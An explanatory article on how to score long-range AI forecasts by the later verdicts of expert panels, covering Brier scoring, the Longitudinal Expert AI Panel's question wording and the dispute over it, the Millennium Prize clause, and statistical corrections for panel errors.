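# Scoring long-range AI forecasts by the verdicts of later expert panels

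## Why some AI forecasts have to be judged by a panel

A machine forecaster is an AI system, usually a large language model, that gives probabilities or estimates for future outcomes. If asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March, for example, it might search the news, check how often the bank has cut in similar conditions, and answer 35%. The best of these systems now do about as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuously running public test, though the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals still finished ahead of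 the ten best bots in summer 2026, but Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the margin was far from statistically significant.

Those results mostly concern questions that were resolved within weeks or months and had answers anyone could look up. People also want forecasts on questions that no statistic will settle, such as whether AI progress over the next five years will be rapid, or whether AI's contribution to the proof of some conjecture will turn out to be essential. One way to score such a forecast is to keep it, gather experts once the date has passed, and treat their verdict as the answer.

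### How scoring normally works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an example of the ordinary method. It draws questions automatically from nine sources, including prediction markets, forecasting platforms, and datasets such as stock prices or counts of protests. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of a September 2025 question about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400 m individual medley world record a month later. The forecaster gives a probability, and when the date arrives, a program looks up the answer. Forecasters call this step resolution, and they call the answer ground truth when a measurement or public record fixes it without anyone's overall judgment.

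The usual score is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. If it believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates to 90%, its expected score rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Any other report would also be worse than 70%.

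### Where this breaks down

Scoring a forecast about a distant date is mostly a matter of waiting. For each dataset question, Karger and colleagues collect forecasts at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years, and plan to resolve all of them to ground truth. But the first round with both humans and language models took place in July 2024, so its five-year forecasts fall due in 2029 and its ten-year forecasts in 2034. For short horizons, researchers have found a way to avoid the wait. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) contains 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026, after the training data of the tested models ends, so that a tester can score the answers at once. This method only works for horizons no longer than the gap between the end of a model's training data and today, so it can't be used for ten-year forecasts.

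During a long wait, the data needed to score a forecast can also become unavailable. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, tried out a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch, which gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast will score about 0.005 if they don't halve and about 0.86 if they do, but finding out which happened will require a count of infections comparable with today's. Most people with a cold never see a doctor, so that count has to be estimated. If the agency that produces the estimate changes its method or stops publishing it, the forecast may have to be scored against a nowcast, an expert's best estimate of a quantity's present value when no reliable data exist. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of human forecasts with horizons of ten years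 or more, reports that many were too imprecise to judge and that the information needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find.

Some outcomes come in degrees. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, is the obvious example. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labor, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116, 69 years later. If someone records a forecast of "AGI by 2040" without choosing between such definitions, whoever resolves it has to choose. A question writer can replace the vague term with a test score, but then the forecast is about the score rather than AGI. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues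 (2020) wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* that there were no metrics of progress for high-level machine intelligence, the target of many early surveys.

Counterfactual questions are the hardest, because waiting doesn't settle them. Whether an AI contribution to a proof was essential depends on what mathematicians would have managed without it, which nobody will ever observe. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, discusses a political example, whether electing one party harms the economy or that party wins office when the economy is already in trouble. Prediction markets can't pay out on that question because they need an observable event. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts in Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can load an old save, change one thing and watch what follows. Outside a game they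 can't do this, so someone has to weigh the evidence and judge the answer.

### The panel procedure

The procedure has five steps.

1. **Store the forecast.** The organiser records the exact question, the probability, the date, and what produced the number: model version, prompt, search tools.
2. **Wait** until the date the forecast was about.
3. **Convene judges** who know the subject.
4. **Obtain verdicts.** The judges consider the evidence and answer the question, and the organiser combines their answers by a rule such as majority vote. The result is the panel verdict.
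5. **Compute the score** by putting the verdict where the outcome used to stand in the formula.

In an invented example, a machine forecaster in 2026 gives 70% to the claim that, by the end of 2031, mathematicians will have proved a certain conjecture with an essential contribution from AI. In 2032 nine mathematicians meet, and seven vote yes, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If three of the seven had voted no, the verdict would have flipped and the same forecast about the same events would have scored 0.49, about five times worse. Statistical corrections for wrong verdicts exist, but this example leaves them out.

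A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster reason to report its honest probability of whatever determines the score. When a panel judges the forecast, the same rule applies, but the score depends on the panel's vote. Suppose a system thinks a mathematical contribution will be essential but expects the mathematicians on the panel to be reluctant to say so. It can then expect a better score if it reports a lower probability.

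An intersubjective metric, by contrast, scores forecasters now by comparing their answers with other people's. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a version called reciprocal scoring, in which teams of top forecasters predict the median of each other's forecasts and learn within days how close they came.

Another quick substitute is to check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. If a system gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader could profit from the contradiction. Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use that profit to measure inconsistency. They found that this measure correlates with Brier scores on resolved questions, which makes it useful, but a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong about 2035.

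### A 25-year wait with no panel

Some long-range forecasts can be scored without judges. For example, in 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to forecast world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last answers came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues then scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

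In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare officially that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 he also asked whether a secession or boundary change would succeed, with recognition from at least one other state. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, taking about a minute per country. Change was uncommon but not negligible. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 9 of the 40 border questions and 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (one about India and two each about Pakistan and North Korea, which were included in both years).

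On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists. They also beat a formula that always predicted the true base rate, which no one could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that was not significant. The samples were small, and Tetlock and colleagues say they picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

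The outcomes were matters of record, largely because of how the questions were worded, so the researchers could do the scoring themselves. Israel counts as a "no" throughout because the question was about declarations, and Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. If Tetlock had asked which countries would be nuclear powers "in effect", somebody would have had to decide whether Israel was one.

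Some codings were open to dispute, so the team rescored the forecasts with the contested answers changed. Treating India as a declared power from 1988 did not change the five-year scores. Counting the border between China and India as changed raised the 25-year border scores from 0.15 to 0.17, about equally for specialists and non-specialists. A few arguable resolutions therefore made little difference to these scores. But a panel that rules on "rapid" or "essential" faces an arguable resolution on every question, and Tetlock's data don't show how much that would affect scores.

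The study also shows how little anyone can fix in a long-range forecasting study once the forecasts have been collected. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which is very coarse for rare events, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues wrote that they should have used a finer method, but by then they were 25 years too late to change it.

### Isn't the model obsolete by then?

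Most people first object that nobody will still be using the model by the time a panel judges its forecast, and the objection is serious. A panel meeting today to judge a five-year forecast would be scoring a model from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even one year makes a difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, has a Brier score of 0.117, and a model that ran a year later has 0.102. That improvement of 0.015 is nearly as large as the 0.017 gap that then remained between the best models and superforecasters.

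A newer model can't be tested fairly on the old questions either. The training data of a model trained in 2031 would include accounts of what happened between 2026 and 2031, so its "forecast" for those years would be partly memory. Nobody in 2031 can therefore use a panel's score to judge how accurate the current model is, or which of two current models to trust. A leaderboard of current models would need short-range questions.

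The score can provide evidence about things that outlast a single model, such as the forecasting method. The top system on ForecastBench in July 2026, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, runs searches, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final number. Its overall design had stayed much the same since January. If an organiser stores forecasts from the same model with and without such a pipeline, the difference in scores is evidence about the pipeline's effect. This evidence weakens with time, because a stronger model may take the same steps unprompted. Bastani and colleagues already expect models to start searching for information without being told to.

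An organiser could also use scores to compare models in the same family, by putting the same ten-year questions to an older and a newer release on the same day. A decade later, the scores would show whether the progress visible on short-range questions carried over to long-range ones. Both releases have to answer on the same day because a model that answered two years later would only have to predict eight years ahead.

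The most lasting lessons will probably be about how well models forecast on different types of question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that models' accuracy depends heavily on what they are asked, and that giving them news articles helps in some domains and hurts in others. Models may be poor at forecasting AI progress itself. According to Alexander's November article, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year; in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts dispute that the pattern is real. But if panels in the 2030s kept finding that several models' forecasts of AI progress had been too low, users would have reason to be wary of later models' forecasts on that subject.

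Tetlock's study is useful for its finding that specialist knowledge helped with forecasts about nuclear proliferation but not with forecasts about borders. That finding was still relevant in 2022, even though it no longer mattered who had answered in 1988.

### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have used a later panel's verdict to score an AI forecast made five or more years ahead, mostly because language models have been making organised forecasts for only a few years. The benchmark that Paleka and Sudhir released resolves in 2028. The first five-year forecasts on ForecastBench resolve in 2029 and will be checked against data rather than by judges.

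In a 2020 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts ranked how to validate forecasts that have not fully resolved near the top of the priorities for research on forecasting AI progress. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues still list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Some potential judges already take part in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey that, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, covers AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. For now, the evidence on how such panels behave comes from human forecasts that people judged decades later and from experiments on judging.

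## Wording a question that a future panel will answer

The Forecasting Research Institute has already written several questions for a future panel, as part of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys, which drew forecasts from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. These forecasters are all human, but the same wording would apply to an AI forecaster, because the same vote in 2030 would decide its score. The organiser can ask a human forecaster in 2030 how she interpreted a question, but if a model's developer has withdrawn it by then, the organiser can check its interpretation only if they stored its reasoning with its forecast.

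### How LEAP settles its questions

The institute settles questions by ground truth where it can. One question is about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems, and the answer will be the figure published by the research group Epoch AI. If Epoch AI stops reporting scores, the institute will resolve the question "with input from" at least three experts in AI testing who don't sit on the panel. Murphy and colleagues use the same kind of fallback for questions about driverless taxis and employment. They don't say how the experts' opinions will be combined into one number, so the institute's staff seem to make the final decision. They also note that reports may stop because models score above 90% and the test is no longer informative. The institute is therefore more likely to need the fallback if AI progress has been fast.

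Where no suitable data exist, the institute will ask LEAP panelists for nowcasts on the resolution date. For a question about the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, it will look first for a new edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, then for a similar study, and will turn to the panel only if it finds neither. Forecasters saw a baseline of 2% from an early version of the St. Louis study, but a later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the institute now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the old baseline but about four times the new one.

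The remaining method is an intersubjective metric, which doesn't require an outcome. The institute didn't use this method to resolve any questions in the first three surveys. It plans to use such a metric to reward panelists for honest nowcasts, and apparently for honest votes in 2030, but in 2025 it had not yet chosen one.

The institute calls the panel's 2030 vote on AI progress "ground truth". That is accurate if the forecast is about how the panel will vote, because anyone can count the votes. If people read it as a forecast about AI, the result is only the panel's judgment, which may be wrong.

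### Votes on the state of AI

In December 2030 the institute will ask LEAP's panelists, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" They will choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress, each described in several paragraphs. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that took an experienced person eight hours in 2025. In the moderate scenario it can do almost all jobs of up to five days, and in the rapid scenario no human freelancer can beat it. The descriptions also cover science, novels, songs, driving and housework.

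Some of the wording prevents disputes. The scenarios describe what AI can do rather than how widely people use it, so panelists can ignore regulation and slow adoption. A capability counts if at least one existing system has it, with about the same reliability as a human professional and at a computing cost no higher than that professional's 2025 salary.

Panelists get no guidance on how to weigh one capability against another. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes with occasional human help. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the most famous problem in mathematics. If robots still can't reliably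 load dishwashers in 2030, a panelist who cares most about science could honestly vote "rapid" and one who cares most about physical work could vote "slow", even if they agree on every fact. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that people may see different speeds in different areas, but ask only for the best overall match.

In January 2031 the institute will also ask panelists whether each of seven cognitive limitations of AI remains serious. The list comes from panelists' answers to an earlier open question and includes hallucination, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. Panelists can only agree or disagree, and the share who agree becomes the answer. A limitation is serious if it still constrains the economic value or real-world impact of the best systems. This definition is easy to meet, since almost any flaw costs somebody money. Some items also combine several abilities. One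 covers both noticing one's own errors and continuing to learn after training. If the systems of 2031 can learn continually but still can't tell when they are wrong, panelists will have to guess which half matters more.

In the eighth survey, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Those years assume that the panel agrees at some point, so on their own they overstate the forecasters' confidence. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

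The same post contains two definitions of AGI. In the main text, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. It may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In a footnote, the institute describes its AGI question as about the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote has no cost limit and doesn't mention a panel.

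These definitions could easily give different answers. A system that beat 95% of professionals in every occupation, but never the very best, would be AGI under the main text but not the footnote. A system that beat the very best at twenty times their price would be AGI only under the footnote. If the panelists of 2045 use one definition and the forecasters of 2026 had the other in mind, the score won't measure the forecasts' accuracy. The panelists therefore have to vote on the exact text that the forecasters saw.

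The recorded year of agreement also depends on how often the panel is polled. The institute has planned its monthly surveys through 2028, and somebody has to keep asking the question after that. If a successor polls the panel only once every five years, the recorded year could be almost five years late.

Murphy and colleagues say the institute won't resolve one of its broadest questions because it is "inherently subjective". They offer prizes for the best written reasons for a forecast instead. The question asks where AI will stand in 2040 on the "technological Richter scale", on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. When the institute asked the question again in 2026, the average expected level among experts who took both surveys had risen from 7.86 to 8.06.

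The scale is hardly more subjective than the choice between slow and rapid progress, so the institute could have asked what share of panelists will put AI at level 9 in 2040 and scored everyone on the vote. Because it left the question unresolved, it learned what forecasters think about AI itself but will never be able to say who was right. For the 2030 question, it did ask forecasters to predict the panel's vote, and an argument followed about what their answers meant.

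### The dispute over the 2030 question

In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would be closest to the slow one. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard argued that predicting a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't tell you how likely the candidate is to win.

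The blogger titotal then analyzed the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (December 2025) and found that the institute had treated three different questions as one.

| What the forecaster estimates | Where this version appeared | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that progress will be rapid | Main text of the report | Nothing that everyone would accept |
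| The probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | A footnote, as titotal reads it | The winning option in the 2030 vote |
| The share of panelists who will choose "rapid" | The survey itself | The count in the 2030 vote |

The answers can differ widely. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23% to the survey question, even though she sees no chance that progress will be rapid or that "rapid" will win the vote. A colleague who expects a unanimous panel, with a 23% chance that it says "rapid", should also answer 23%. The institute scores these estimates by their squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible results, which for the colleague is 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%.

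The institute's original reading works in the colleague's case. A forecaster who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct should predict a share equal to her own probability of the event. Suppose a survey scored by squared error asks what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 51%, though Bouchard, who gave this example, thought the only sensible answers were 0% and 100%. But few people would work that out in the middle of a survey, and experts are much less likely to be unanimous about "rapid" progress than about an eruption.

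Nobody knows how many panelists misread the institute's question. It runs to about three and a half pages with the scenario descriptions, and titotal notes that nothing at the end reminded forecasters what they were supposed to estimate. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. Forecasters had already interpreted another LEAP question, about AI in schools, in opposite ways, so Murphy and colleagues dropped it from their analysis.

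The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert predicted that 23% of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and it made the same change to its announcement of the results. This fixed the description, but it couldn't show what forecasters had meant by their numbers.

The institute's researchers still defended the design. They want to measure their forecasters' accuracy, but experts may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question about AI progress with no agreed answer to score against. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that the panel deserves more trust than any single member. He gave the example of an expert called Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. If Bob has to predict what his peers will say, researchers can still learn something from him and reward him for accuracy. A commenter on titotal's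 post added that survey researchers often ask people about others' opinions because respondents answer more honestly that way.

These are good reasons for asking about the vote, but they don't justify reading the answer as a belief about AI. As titotal replied, a person who gives a 50% chance that the panel will say "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel will recognise it, or may think the panel votes at random. We can't tell which from the number alone. Karger also said that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted that, but thought the question mattered because it was one of the few about AI progress in general.

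Bouchard also had an objection that the correction didn't address. The slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, and panelists can't choose "none of these". On Metaculus, the median forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, later than robots arrive in the slow scenario. In a comment under titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. Such an ambitious lowest option may raise everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors answered that "best matches" also covers slower worlds, and that other people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened.

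A year later, the Riemann proof makes the "slow" scenario look too modest about mathematics, whatever happens with robots. Bouchard is still right about the design of the question. If AI progress had stopped in 2025, an honest panelist would have had to vote "slow", just as they would if progress had matched the scenario exactly. A fourth option for little or no progress would separate these two outcomes.

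titotal's remedy was to split the question into parts:

- how likely progress is to be slow, moderate or rapid;
- how likely each of these is to be the panel's most common answer;
- what share of the panel will say "rapid" if progress really is rapid, in the forecaster's own estimation.

This suits a machine forecaster because survey fatigue doesn't affect a model. Its prediction of the panel's most common choice would get an ordinary Brier score, and its direct answer would give its own assessment of AI. The last part is harder to use, although titotal thought it could be scored. It applies only if the forecaster itself later judges progress to have been rapid, so in 2030 somebody would have to run the old model again with five years of news in its prompt and get its judgment.

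### The Millennium Prize clause

Murphy and colleagues also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part in the survey between August 18 and September 15, 2025. Their median forecast for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

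The answer is no unless the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Five mathematicians who specialise in the field vote on whether the help was substantial. A majority must agree that the AI-assisted part of the solution is original, is important, and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

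The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge announced the proof on November 20. By the next day, two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library had endorsed it. By early December there was no public sign that the Forecasting Research Institute had called the mathematicians' vote.

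It is unclear whether the vote is due. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, describes the announcement of a formally verified proof as a moment of "enormous historic significance". It then says that reaching the required human understanding will be arduous, and that Clay's rules are based on broad acceptance as well as correctness. One reader could take this as a credible report of a solution, especially since Alpöge says Claude helped. Another could object that Clay has so far reported only an announcement, and will report a solution when it awards the prize.

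That choice could decide the score of every forecast for 2027. Suppose a forecaster gave 20%. If the December statement counts and the mathematicians vote yes, the Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the institute waits for an award that Clay makes in 2029, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, although the mathematics is the same. To forecast well under the award rule, a machine forecaster would have to predict how quickly Clay makes awards as well as how quickly AI progresses.

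If five mathematicians do vote, they will have to decide which part of the solution is "AI-assisted". By Alpöge's account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The suggestion may be original and important, but perhaps another mathematician would have thought of it. The proof itself is a library of about 17 million lines of code. Typing it at one line every ten seconds would take a person more than five years without a break, so it is plausible that nobody could have produced it without AI, but the judges may not consider writing out the code original.

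"Without the AI" is ambiguous too. If it means without Claude, a judge might vote no because a rival company's model would soon have found a proof. If it means without any AI, the judge has to estimate what human mathematicians would have managed alone, with no time limit specified. Mowshowitz mentions that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo is working on a different potential proof, in a 940-page manuscript that Masullo says is far from ready. Two judges might agree that people would probably have proved the hypothesis around 2080, but one could vote no because a proof would have come eventually, and the other yes because it would have come too late to matter.

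A single vote on three conditions can also fail even when most judges accept each condition. Suppose one of five judges doubts only that the AI's part was original, another only that it was important, and a third only that it needed AI, while the other two accept all three conditions. Four judges accept each condition, but only two can agree with the whole statement, so the answer is no.

More exact wording would remove most of these difficulties. The organiser could ask the judges first to name the AI's contribution, and then to say whether mathematicians without any AI system would probably have produced a proof by the end of 2040. The judges could vote separately on originality, importance and necessity, and the organiser could combine the results using a rule that forecasters had seen in advance.

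A question without a panel still requires judgment. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working on its own to solve a Millennium Prize Problem and to have the proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Publication is easy to check, but somebody has to decide what counts as working independently. A proof that Alpöge guided probably doesn't count, and he released it without a paper. That proof could therefore resolve LEAP's question as yes but leave the Metaculus question open.

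### Could it have been done?

The mathematicians' clause is about what people would have achieved without a technology. Forecasters may also want to know what people could have achieved with a technology but never tried to.

Suppose that in 2000 someone forecast that by 2020 an AI could beat every human at the board game Othello after learning only by playing against itself. By 2020 the methods very probably existed, since DeepMind's program AlphaZero had already mastered chess and Go that way. But if nobody had built a strong Othello program, a panel reading the forecast literally would score it as wrong. A forecaster who had guessed which games researchers would find interesting would score better, even if she had misjudged the technology.

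An organiser can avoid this by asking experts whether a team with the AI technology of 2020 could have built such a program. The question must state a budget, because a project that is hopeless for a university laboratory may be easy for a large company. It must also define the technology of 2020. If it restricts only the chips, the team could still use training methods published since then. Finally, it must tell the judges how confident they need to be to vote yes. If they need to be more than 95% confident, a panel whose members all think success was 90% likely will unanimously vote no.

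*Long list of AI questions*, a collection of candidate questions for forecasters, includes some that a future panel would have to answer. One concerns the time between the first AI that could automate 65% of current labour and the release of an equally capable free, open-source program. The AI only has to be capable of automating that labour, so employment figures won't show when it first existed. Another question is whether AI will generate most of the design work behind at least 15% of new US patents, which a "resolution council" answers with its best estimate.

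LEAP mostly avoids such questions by requiring that a system exist. For AGI, the system must even be on the market, so one that a company built and kept for its own research wouldn't count. But LEAP's question about drug sales does include a counterfactual. Murphy and colleagues count a drug as AI-discovered if its development made significant use of AI in processes that probably wouldn't have happened without AI capabilities from after 2022. The institute's staff will first look at what the drug's maker has reported. If they are still unsure, they will consult at least five outside experts and follow the majority.

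Those experts will have to imagine how a company would have searched for the drug with older tools, and no experiment will show whether they are right. A panel on the Othello question would have better evidence, because a sceptic could build the program with 2020 hardware and methods and see how well it plays. A comparable test would not be possible for the Riemann hypothesis, because any mathematicians who tried to prove it without AI would already know that a proof exists.

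## Computing a score from a verdict that may be wrong

Mathematicians can misjudge whether a proof needed AI, and a whole panel can misjudge whether AI progress was rapid. The Brier score doesn't correct for these errors, because the organiser enters the verdict as if it had come from a public record. If the panel is fallible, a forecaster can score better by reporting something other than its real belief, and the organiser can prefer the worse of two forecasters. Formulas can correct both problems, but the organiser has to know how often the panel is wrong to use them.

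All of this assumes that each question has a right answer, which the panel may miss. That assumption is plausible for a question like whether a team could have built a strong Othello program in 2020. It is less clear for a question like whether progress was "rapid", because people who agree on every fact can still vote differently.

### The forecaster's best report

Let p be the forecaster's probability that the event will happen, and r the probability it reports. Let s be the chance that the panel says yes if the event happens, and f the chance that it says yes if the event doesn't happen. (In the Brier formula given earlier, f stood for the forecast.) A perfect panel has s = 1 and f = 0.

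The panel can say yes correctly, with probability ps, or by mistake, with probability (1 − p)f. The total probability of a yes is

q = ps + (1 − p)f.

The expected Brier score is q(r − 1)² + (1 − q)r², which simplifies to (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot control the second term, so it minimizes its expected score by reporting r = q instead of p.

titotal gives an example with numbers. A forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. It expects the panel to say "rapid" with probability 90% if that is true and 20% if it isn't. Its best report is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%, well above its actual belief. If the panel were wrong 10% of the time in each direction, the best report would be 28%.

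The report is too high in both cases because the forecaster thinks rapid progress is unlikely, which makes a mistaken yes more likely than a mistaken no. With the 90% and 20% panel, a forecaster should move every probability toward two thirds. Even a forecaster certain that progress won't be rapid should report 20%.

Anyone who knows s and f can recover the belief p from the reported probability q, since p = (q − f)/(s − f). Here p is (0.36 − 0.20)/0.70, or 23%. Usually only the forecaster knows the values assumed for the panel, but an organiser can ask a machine forecaster for p, s and f separately and store all three.

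The best answer also depends on the scoring formula when the question is about a share of votes, as in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey. Suppose a panel has 57 members, and the same forecaster expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 to choose it otherwise. Under squared error the best answer is the mean, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, which is about 20 votes or 35% of the panel. Under absolute error it is the median, 11 votes. Raising the answer from 11 to 12 would add one vote of error with probability 77% and remove one with probability 23%. (titotal gives the lower number of votes as 13, but the results in the post, 20 and 11, follow from 11.)

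Absolute error is a poor choice here because a forecaster who thought rapid progress had a 1% chance would give the same answer, 11 votes, as one who thought it had a 49% chance. With squared error, the answer at least changes with the forecaster's belief.

### Random errors favour timid forecasts

Random mistakes by the panel hurt confident forecasters more than cautious ones, even over many questions.

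Suppose the panel is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, and an event has happened. A forecast of 100% scores 0 if the panel is right and 1 if it is wrong, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. A forecast of 85% scores 0.0225 or 0.7225, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0.0225 + 0.1 × 0.7225 = 0.0925. The 85% forecast has the lower, and therefore better, expected score, although the 100% forecast was closer to what happened.

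If e is the error rate in each direction, the expected score is

(1 − 2e) × (the score against the true answer) + e × [r² + (1 − r)²].

The second term is a penalty that grows with the forecast's confidence. When e is 10%, the penalty is 0.05 for a forecast of 50% and 0.10 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. The difference of 0.05 is about three times the 0.017 gap between the best models and superforecasters in 2025. More questions would let the organiser measure the penalty more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

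Errors in a panel's verdicts can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose 98% of a large set of events happen, and one system gives each event a probability of 98% while another gives each 88%. Against the true answers, the first system has an average Brier score of 0.020 and the second 0.030, where lower is better. Against the verdicts of a panel that is wrong 10% of the time, the first averages 0.112 and the second 0.103. An organiser who relied on the panel would pick the wrong system, and a developer who tuned a model on such scores would train it to understate its confidence.

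### Correcting for known error rates

Researchers in machine learning have the same problem with training data, because some of the labels are wrong. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that a simple adjustment makes the average score come out as if every label had been right. In the notation used here, the corrected Brier score is

- [(1 − f)(r − 1)² − (1 − s)r²] / (s − f) if the panel says yes;
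- [s r² − f(r − 1)²] / (s − f) if the panel says no.

Each line takes the score for the panel's answer and subtracts a fraction of the score for the opposite answer. These fractions make the mistakes cancel on average. The numbers below are for the event that happened and the panel with 10% errors (s = 0.9, f = 0.1).

| | Forecast of 100% | Forecast of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the true answer | 0 | 0.0225 |
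| Expected score, uncorrected | 0.10 | 0.0925 |
| Corrected score if the panel says yes | −0.125 | −0.065 |
| Corrected score if the panel says no | 1.125 | 0.81 |
| Expected score, corrected | 0 | 0.0225 |

For the forecast of 100%, the last row is 0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × 1.125 = 0. The better forecast again gets the better score, and by the right amount.

Liu and Chen (2018) applied this correction to scoring forecasts in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*. They proved that the corrected score is proper, so a forecaster does best by reporting its true belief. The forecaster in titotal's example could simply say 23%. An organiser could ask directly how likely rapid progress is and still use the panel's vote to score the answer, which would avoid much of the confusion over what the survey's forecasters meant.

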